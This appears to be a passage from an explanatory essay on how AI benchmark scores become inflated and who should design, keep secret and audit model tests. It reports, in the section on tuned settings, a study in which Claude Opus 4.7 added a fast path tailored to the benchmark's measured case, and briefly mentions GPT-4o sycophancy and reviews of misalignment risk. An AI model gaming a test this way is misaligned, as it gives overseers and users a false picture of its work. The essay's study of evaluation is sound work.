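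Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Between evenly matched models, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14 points by chance, and the best of 27 about 13.

The gain is larger when there are fewer votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. The gap was noise, but a developer allowed to keep the higher rating would still have gained four places. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical entries would gain about 22 points. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model received 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of roughly two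 standard errors, so some of it was probably real.

Arena also argued that the bias fades as a released model collects new votes. If the site pools old and new votes, doubling the total number of votes halves the bias. Arena had stressed in an earlier reply that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that this did not address the main point, because a company could see dozens of scores before deciding which model to release.

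Fresh votes correct for luck, but they come from the same visitors, whose questions may not resemble those of a company's customers. In one sample of 33,000 conversations from the site, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of the prompts they examined from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Developers with many models on the site see more of these prompts, and the team estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data.

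To estimate how much such data helps, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of the training data that came from the site. They measured how often each version beat Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
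|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while exam accuracy fell slightly. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an automatic judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the site. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with the site's. But that correlation was measured on existing models, and it may weaken for a model trained on similar prompts, much as a reward model's accuracy can fall once a developer optimises against it.

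The experiment is good evidence that a developer can raise a score by training on data from the test's distribution. It doesn't show that any company did so, or how many points doing so would add on the site. The exam also doesn't settle whether the gain was superficial, since a model can become much better at conversation without learning more facts. The improvement could be entirely real for a company whose customers ask the same sorts of questions as the site's visitors.

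### Prompts and tuned settings

A developer can also raise a score without changing the model. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied six small embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find similar texts. Each model receives a short instruction describing the task. The researchers used language models to help write about 40 reasonable instructions for each of 11 datasets, then compared the resulting scores with those on a public leaderboard.

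Most models' published scores were above the median of the scores they got with different prompts, which Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call prompt inflation. Some were well below the median, so the default prompt did not always help. The model bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six models could come first if it used its best prompts and the others used their worst. Developers can't choose their rivals' prompts on a public leaderboard, but they can when they publish their own comparisons.

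Customers who copy a good prompt benefit from it, but those who write their own should expect results closer to the median. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen stress that the inflation can be unintentional, since a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. Their models had at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

Automatic tuning programs take this much further by trying many instructions and worked examples and keeping the best. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. Their proposed correction, SIREN, has five steps:

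1. Stop tuning and freeze a shortlist of candidate configurations.
2. Take questions that the tuning program has not used, and split them at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Give each candidate a weight based on its score on the scoring half.
4. Measure every candidate on the held-out half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with new random splits and average the results.

In symbols, the estimate is

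$$\tilde{\theta} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_k q_{rk}\,T_{rk},$$

where *R* is the number of splits (ten in the experiments), *q*ᵣₖ is candidate *k*'s weight in split *r* and *T*ᵣₖ is its held-out score. A candidate that was lucky on the scoring half gets more weight, but its luck there does not enter the reported score. The method also gives a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in the weights.

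Zhang and colleagues tried this on eleven open-weight models, with two tuning methods and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and law. The winner's score on all the questions averaged 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method. SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of that value. The winner's score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default settings in 109 of 176 comparisons, and SIREN did so in 167.

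That comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule. That rule gives a candidate with 40% accuracy only about 10% more weight than one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to the score of an average candidate on the shortlist, whereas most developers would deploy the best one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences combine estimation error with differences between reporting rules.

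Another method in the same experiments isolates the effect of luck better. It picks a single winner on half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages the scores over ten splits. These averages were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score on all the questions. This gap may still slightly overstate the effect of luck, because choosing with half as many questions sometimes selects a worse candidate. An error of under one point is much smaller than the 17-point difference between the support assistant's two mixes of questions, but it can easily change which of two similar models looks better.

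Tuning can also fit a system to the tested conditions even when luck plays no part. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models repeatedly rewrite small programs for graphics processors. The search kept a new version only if it scored higher on a fixed set of test configurations. It produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster on those configurations, but for 16 of them (30%) the gain did not carry over to a configuration the search had never measured.

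One program, written by Claude Opus 4.7, ran about eight times as fast as the original in the tested configurations but 10% slower than the original in the new one. The model had added a fast path specifically for the case the benchmark measured. Two other programs gave wrong answers in the new configuration, and two more failed only because the hardware could not run them any faster. Nobody had asked the models to game the test. Rerunning the benchmark would have confirmed the eightfold speedup, which was real under the conditions it covered.

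### Evidence that reported scores hold up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. It chose eight leading models, one per developer, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's, and it concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

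The published score for one of the eight models, Mistral Large, came from a third party. Developers reported the other seven scores themselves. Six of those were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference was only 1.1 percentage points. A score had to be off by about 4 to 6 points to count as significant, so the test could have missed moderate inflation in a single model. It also could not detect a favourable choice of questions, since both sides used the same ones. The result is still useful evidence that developers are not inventing scores or getting large hidden gains from special settings on this benchmark.

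A broader analysis from the same group asked whether models look more capable on the benchmarks that developers report. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on one scale by fitting

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \operatorname{logistic}\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where *C*ₘ is the capability of model *m*, *D*ᵦ the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and αᵦ how sharply scores on it rise with capability. Google DeepMind, whose models were among those studied, funded the work and employed two of its authors.

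They estimated capabilities from nine benchmarks that at least one of eight leading developers had reported, then from ten that none had reported. All 19 benchmarks were from 2024 or later, to keep the two groups similar in difficulty. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. The paper equates this with a sixth of a year of progress, but its main estimate of 0.55 units a year makes it closer to a fifth. Randomly dividing the benchmarks often produced gaps at least as large, with *p*-values between 0.10 and 0.37, so the difference was not statistically significant.

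This is fairly strong evidence against a huge gap across the industry. If reported benchmarks exaggerated capabilities by a full year of progress, the analysis would probably have shown it. With only 19 benchmarks, smaller effects are harder to rule out. If the gaps from the random divisions were roughly normally distributed, the *p*-values imply a standard error of about 0.10 to 0.16 units. A true gap of 0.3 units, more than half a year of progress, would therefore also fit the data. Even 0.12 units could matter to a buyer, because the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another.

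The analysis was also poorly suited to detecting selection by individual companies. A benchmark counted as reported for every developer if any one of the eight had published a score on it. Suppose Anthropic reports a coding benchmark on which its models excel, and Google reports an image benchmark on which Google's models excel. Both benchmarks count as reported for both companies, so each company's strength on one offsets its weakness on the other. The average gap could be zero even if each announcement was quite selective.

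Ho and colleagues found what they call weak evidence of specialisation. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests geography from images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. The choice of benchmarks could therefore affect how the two companies' models compare, though these results don't show that either company chose its benchmarks to favour its own models.

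The scores came from the group's own tests and from external sources, so the study mainly tested whether developers had built models to do well on certain benchmarks. It was less able to detect a developer that ran a benchmark under ten settings and published only the best result. The two sets of benchmarks also covered different subjects, so even a significant gap would not have proved that anyone had gamed them.

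### When outsiders change the cases

To find out whether a result will hold elsewhere, an outsider has to change the cases it is based on. Goodall did this by calculation for Tesla's crash rates. With a language model, outsiders can test new cases directly if they have suitable tasks and can run the model.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives a recent example. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and changes their requirements or starting code, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames. The researchers ran two models on both versions with the same software. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

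The paper interprets these drops as a sign that the models had overfitted to familiar benchmarks. But the altered tasks may also be harder, and the drop alone can't separate the two explanations. Testing programmers who had seen neither version could help, because a similar drop in their success rate would suggest that the altered tasks are harder. The original scores came from the researchers' own runs, so the comparison doesn't show that either developer had published an inflated figure. The altered tasks were also adapted from a benchmark rather than sampled from any company's work.

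The order of the models did not change, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test. But a company that needed an agent to complete at least 75% of its tasks would have accepted both models based on the original version and neither based on the altered one.

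## Who should choose the test, and what should be kept secret

The researchers who altered the DeepSWE tasks used cases that neither model's developer had picked, but they had no record of the work any particular company needs done. A developer knows much more about how people use its system, but it also has a stake in the score. Anyone arranging a test has to use the developer's knowledge without letting the developer decide the result.

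Choosing a test means defining what counts as an error, deciding which uses matter, drawing the cases, grading the answers and deciding which results to publish. Different parties can do these tasks.

### What each chooser knows and wants

| Who chooses | Knows most about | Wants | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The system, its training and its use across customers | A product that works, and a good score | Can leave out poor results, and tests mainly for problems it has thought of |
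| Independent evaluator | Testing methods, and results from several companies | A reputation for sound judgement, and continued access | Relies on developers for access and sometimes for money |
| Government institute | Classified hazards | Public safety | High cost, and slow to build expertise in a new field |
| Customer | Its own questions and the harm a wrong answer does | A system that works for its own users | Few cases, few experts and usually no access before release |

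Developers have a good case for choosing at least some of the tests. OpenAI predicted how the frequency of bad behaviour would change by replaying recent conversations, which outsiders generally can't see. Only someone who knew about the poisoned fish recipes would have thought to ask a model about a fishing trip. Developers can also test a model repeatedly while it is still in training. Secrecy matters too, because a detailed set of questions and answers about engineering a pathogen could help someone engineer one. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that if serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, whoever can build one fastest should build it, and that may well be the developer.

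An independent evaluator has no product to sell and has different blind spots from the developer. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before its GPT-4o update but had no launch test for it. An outside tester might also have missed it, but two groups working separately are less likely to overlook the same problem.

Independence is a matter of degree. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to assess them favourably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access and let it use their models for free. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. Before a closed model is released,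 outsiders can test only what its developer allows.

Government institutes can be independent of the companies and can use classified information. Thurnherr and colleagues compare an institute that writes its own tests with three alternatives: hiring contractors, funding outside groups, and leaving the job to companies. Contractors add expertise but take effort to coordinate. Outside groups are freer to experiment and to replicate each other's work, but the institute has less control over quality. They favour a bigger public role where the potential harm is great and both companies and private evaluators have poor incentives. They also warn against exaggerating the need for secrecy. Many tests of biological risk, for example, measure whether a model can help troubleshoot a laboratory method, and writing them doesn't require a security clearance.

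Customers have the most direct claim to choose the test, because they need the system to work on their own cases. In the invented example, only the customer knew that half of its questions were hard. But measuring the assistant's error rate on each kind of question took about 1,120 expert-graded answers, more than many customers could afford. Customers also can't test a product until they have access to it, and what works for one help desk may not work for another.

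The customer, the vendor and an outside evaluator can divide the work of testing. The customer could supply a random sample of logged questions with personal details removed. The vendor could list the proxies it trained on and the places where it suspects the assistant is weak. The evaluator would draw questions from both sources, keep them secret from the vendor, have experts grade the answers and publish the results. The evaluator would also need to confirm that customers get the version it tested. This takes longer than an internal test, and some customers will refuse to share their logs.

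### When an outsider depends on the developer's evidence

An outside reviewer may be free to reach its own conclusions and still have little say over the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The three METR researchers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

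The lack of independent evidence was therefore a bigger problem than Anthropic's power over the text. A reader of a company's report can find weak arguments and unsupported claims, but not a bad result that the company left out.

Outsiders can reduce this dependence by adding their own tests. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a small number of tests during ten business days of access to the model. Reporting 212 scores leaves less room for flattering selection than reporting five, but all 212 benchmarks may still miss the same thing. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

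METR depends on Anthropic for evidence but has still disagreed with it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the next version. The reviewers agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but they thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

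Greater access lets evaluators examine evidence that a company can't publish, but readers may then have to trust the evaluators' interpretation of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that Anthropic can't publish all of its safety evidence, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators would see that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about it. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely state its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to more than one reading, so readers had to trust METR's interpretation.

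*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects to relying on this kind of trust. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to check a company against. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't help develop one. This objection is strongest for new and disputed kinds of risk, and weaker for something like the support assistant's error rate, which any competent evaluator could measure in much the same way.

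OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Anyone reading the results would benefit from knowing whether the assessors could ask for tests and data that the company had not offered.

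### A game between an evaluator and a developer

Whoever chooses the cases also has to decide whether to show them to the developer. The familiar reason for secrecy is that a model may memorise the answers. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a different reason. A developer that knows which tasks a test covers may concentrate on those tasks and neglect others that matter to users, even if it never sees the questions.

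1. There is a universe of tasks. Each task *f* has a weight μ(*f*), its relevance to society, such as how often people need it. The target is a model's average score over the whole universe, using these weights.
2. The evaluator knows some of the tasks and the developer knows some, and there may be tasks that neither has thought of. The developer doesn't know exactly which tasks the evaluator has.
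3. The evaluator announces how it will select tasks and turn the results into a score.
4. The developer builds the model that it expects to score highest.
5. The evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the score, which is the developer's reward.

At step 3, the developer knows the tasks if the test is published. If the test is randomised, the developer knows only how the tasks are selected, so it has to act on its belief π̃ about how likely each task is to come up.

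Suppose customers ask the support assistant equally often about passwords, billing, installation and corrupted files. The evaluator has questions on every subject except corrupted files. The vendor can build either of two assistants, which answer these shares of questions correctly:

| | Each of the other three subjects | Corrupted files | Average for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad assistant | 80% | 80% | 80% |
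| Narrow assistant | 85% | 20% | 69% |

If the evaluator publishes its list of subjects, the vendor builds the narrow assistant, which scores 85% on the test. Suppose instead that the evaluator keeps the list private and announces that it will test one subject drawn from it at random. If the vendor thinks there is a probability *p* that the subject will be corrupted files, it expects the narrow assistant to score 85 − 65*p* percent. The broad assistant has the better expected score once *p* is above about 8%. This holds even though the evaluator has no questions about corrupted files, because *p* depends only on what the vendor thinks is on the list.

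### What the theorems establish

Truong and colleagues prove that a published, fixed test that omits any part of the universe can't guarantee the best outcome for society. For every such test, there is some universe and some set of weights for which the developer's best response is not the model society would prefer.

This is an existence claim, so it doesn't show that any particular public benchmark misleads developers. If repairing corrupted files takes the same skills as installing software, a published test of installation may lead developers to improve both. The proof adds a task that the test omits, on which some other model does so much better that it becomes the best overall. The same construction also works against a private test, because the added task can be one the developer has never thought of.

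For a randomised test of a single task, Truong and colleagues bound society's loss:

$$\max_\theta u(\theta) - u(\theta_M) \le 4B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde{\pi}), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde{\pi}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_f |\mu(f)-\tilde{\pi}(f)|.$$

Here *u*(θ) is the usefulness of model θ, its weighted average score over the universe, and θ_M is the model the developer builds. *B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV is the total variation distance between the developer's belief and the true weights, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the developer expects the evaluator to test exactly what society needs, the loss is zero.

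Usefulness is an average of task scores, so the loss can't exceed *B*, and the bound gives no information once TV reaches 1/4. It doesn't take an extreme shift to reach 1/4. Suppose the vendor finds out that corrupted files are not on the list and gives each of the other subjects a probability of one third. TV is then exactly 1/4. *B* is 60 percentage points (80% against 20% on corrupted files), so the bound allows a loss of 60 points when the actual loss is 11. A tighter version of the proof compares the two models task by task and halves the constant, to 2*B*·TV. This gives 30 points in the example, which is still loose, but the bound stays informative until TV reaches 1/2.

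Whether secrecy helps depends on what developers believe, which Truong and colleagues acknowledge is not always measurable or consistent. A developer that assumes the evaluator is poorly informed will narrow its model even if the test is secret. A developer that knows no more than the evaluator has no extra knowledge that secrecy could lead it to use. The game also assumes a single evaluator whose score the developer cannot avoid. In practice, developers choose which benchmarks to highlight when they release a model, and one that expects a poor result on a private test may promote a different benchmark.

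### How a repeated test leaks

A score from one random task is too noisy to be much use to customers, so evaluators will want to test several. If each round uses *k* tasks and σ² is the variance of scores between tasks, the variance of the average is about σ²/*k*. But the developer also learns from the tasks it sees. After *t* rounds it has seen *kt* of them, and if the evaluator never changes what it tests, the bound on the loss becomes

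$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+|\mathcal{F}|},$$

where |ℱ| is the number of tasks in the universe. This reaches *B*, and so becomes uninformative, when the number of tasks revealed is a third of the size of the universe. The table applies the two formulas to a universe of 400 tasks, assuming that each task is a single question that the model has an even chance of answering correctly.

| Tasks per round | Standard error of the score | Rounds until the bound gives no information |
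|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 134 |
| 8 | 18 points | 17 |
| 32 | 9 points | 5 |

On a weekly leaderboard, 17 rounds take about four months, and a standard error of 18 points would be too large to distinguish most competing models. An evaluator can reduce σ, and therefore the standard error, by making each task a large set of similar questions.

The formula also assumes that the developer knows the whole universe and starts with accurate beliefs about it. The proof gives those initial beliefs as much weight as |ℱ| observed tasks, or 400 here. A developer that held them less firmly would learn the evaluator's habits much faster. If its initial beliefs counted for only 30 observed tasks, the bound would stop being informative after 10 tasks.

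Updating the test counters the leakage. In the model, the evaluator finds a gap in its coverage each round and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks around that gap, so the developer's old observations gradually go out of date. In the long run, the fraction in the bound settles at no more than

$$\frac{k}{k+\rho|\mathcal{F}|}.$$

If the evaluator moves a tenth of the weight each round, ρ|ℱ| is 40. The bound then stays informative indefinitely, as long as each round reveals at most 13 tasks.

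Real evaluators may struggle to update that fast. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, Stanford's public collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. Finding the gaps is also hard. One version of the theory assumes that users report failures, and report severe ones more often. Users would report a broken password reset, but not a convincing wrong answer that they believe, so an evaluator that relied on complaints would tend to miss cases in which users approve of incorrect answers.

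### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues tested the theory on tasks with a realistic structure. They took 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and used a statistical method to identify eight underlying skills. The evaluator in their simulation could see only four of these skills, so from a pool of 400 tasks it could use only the 90 that depended on those four alone. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills, so improving one meant giving up some of another.

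In a single round, publishing the evaluator's tasks kept the developer focused on the visible skills, no matter how many tasks were published. When the test was private and randomised, a developer that knew all eight skills and could sample enough tasks came close to the best possible result for society. The benefit was smaller when the developer knew fewer of the hidden skills.

The team then ran 200 rounds with different values of *k* and ρ. The loss grew steadily if the test was never updated, and faster when each round revealed more tasks, but with updates it rose and then fell. The total loss varied at least 90-fold across the combinations. It was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated the test. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks operate this way by default.

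They also derived a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but it was only a rough guide in the simulation. It gave about 10 tasks in one setting and 12 in another, while total cost was lowest at 3 and 34, respectively. In the second setting, a wide range of values did nearly as well. The runs in both settings set σ to √2, but scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. With σ at 0.5, the formula would give 3 or 4 tasks in the second setting.

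The exam data made the relationships between tasks realistic but provided no evidence about how companies behave. The simulated developers maximised their expected scores because the researchers programmed them to. The simulation therefore shows that the argument still works with limited data and realistic overlaps between skills, but whether real developers broaden their models when a test is secret remains an open question.

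### Secret cases and a public design

A simpler reason to keep benchmarks private is that answers to public ones leak. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early example. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none out of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older solutions.

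When a test is secret, outsiders can't judge whether its cases resemble their own, or look for wrong answer keys and faults like the empty answers that one official run scored as zero. A company that runs a private benchmark may also sell services to the developers it ranks, and outsiders couldn't tell whether this had influenced its choice of cases.

In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (questions, answers and scoring rules) secret while publishing its design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American college admission test, works roughly like this. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards institute NIST similarly kept its face-recognition test images secret, tested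 every vendor on the same data in the same environment, and published detailed results.

A student remembers only a few exam questions, but an evaluator who tests a language model through a company's online service has to send the company the full text of every question, which the company could log. In the evaluation game, each of these questions counts as revealed, even if the evaluator never publishes it. The evaluator can ask the company to promise not to keep logs, or run the model on machines that the developer doesn't control, though many developers will refuse this second option for their best models.

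The proposal for a public design is also hard to reconcile with the evaluation game. If the design document listed only passwords, billing and installation, the vendor would know it could ignore corrupted files. Secret questions would still prevent memorisation, but the vendor would again have a reason to build the narrow assistant. The evaluator could instead publish every subject the test is meant to cover over time, including those for which it is still writing questions, and keep each round's selection secret. It would have to add those unfinished subjects eventually, or developers would learn from experience that they never appear.

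How much an evaluator should keep secret depends on who will use the result. A customer deciding whether to buy an assistant needs to know what the test covered. A public leaderboard that runs for years has more reason to hide its questions from developers. Once an evaluator has replaced a set of questions, it can publish the old ones so that outsiders can check them, though this also shows developers what it tends to ask.

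### Plans, complete results and reporting standards

Some remedies limit what a developer can do with its results even when it chooses the cases. One is for the developer or evaluator to record the test plan before running anything, including the strata, the number of cases in each, the grading rules, the number of variants and the score that would count as a failure. The software company's 10% limit on wrong answers is more convincing if it set the limit before it saw the error rate.

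A plan written in advance can still omit risks that its writers overlooked. If OpenAI had committed to its tests for the GPT-4o update beforehand, the plan would have omitted sycophancy too. A rigid plan could also discourage testers from following up a surprising failure, so plans should allow extra tests as long as the report labels them as unplanned. A developer that sees an outside evaluator's plan early can train its model to pass the tests. The evaluator can avoid this by giving the plan to a third party before testing begins, then publishing it with the results.

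If a leaderboard publishes every submitted score, readers can see that a company entered, say, 27 variants and allow for luck in the best one's score. Developers may object that this exposes failed experiments and unreleased products. They could respond by testing fewer variants, or by moving their experiments to their own tests, where the leaderboard's rules don't apply. Developers also learn something about a leaderboard's private test from each score they receive. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, limits this by giving entrants feedback on one set of cases and deciding the final ranking on another.

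Reporting results by stratum lets customers recalculate the error for their own mix, but it requires more graded cases and shows developers what the test contains. For the support assistant, the benefit outweighs these drawbacks, because the vendor gains little from learning that the test includes both easy and hard questions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a standard for what developers should report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, although not all of them apply to every test. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The criteria cover the questions and grading, the exact model version, the uncertainty in the scores and how human experts did. Under one criterion, the report should state what result would have proved the developer's conclusion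 wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 8 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied fully, and for another 8 the best report complied only partly. No report met the other 7, which included giving an example question and stating concrete conditions that would have falsified the conclusions. All three assessors had helped to create the standard, though they shared their judgements with the companies' safety teams before finalising them. The reports date from spring 2025, before the standard came out, so they show what developers did unprompted and don't indicate current practice.

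One of their examples shows how a test's format can hide an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, later tested both models in a harder format that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored the recommendation.

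The report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but no example question. Reed and colleagues note that readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or complex planning. They argue that publishing a single example, redacted if necessary, would preserve most of the benefits of secrecy. The test is also so small that a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

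STREAM's summary checklist has no item for who chose the questions or which tests the developer ran but left out. A report could therefore satisfy every criterion for ten favourable tests and omit an unfavourable eleventh. The standard makes published results much easier to interpret, but preventing selective reporting requires something more, such as a plan fixed in advance or an outsider with access to the company's records.

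### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. California's SB 53 already requires developers to publish safety frameworks, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law will require this from January 1, 2027.

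Neither duty by itself stops the developer from choosing the test cases. A safety framework sets out how a company will assess its own models, so the company can publish one and still select every case. An independent auditor could confirm that the company ran all the tests in its framework and reported them accurately, without choosing any of them. Voluntary commitments leave the same gap. Anthropic describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a pledge to partner with external auditors or evaluators, which leaves open who will pick the cases.

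The Illinois audits have not begun, so we don't yet know whether auditors will choose their own test cases or mainly review the developer's. Until that is clear, a buyer who relies on an audited result should ask the auditor which tests it designed, which it only reran, and whether it saw the results the developer chose not to publish.
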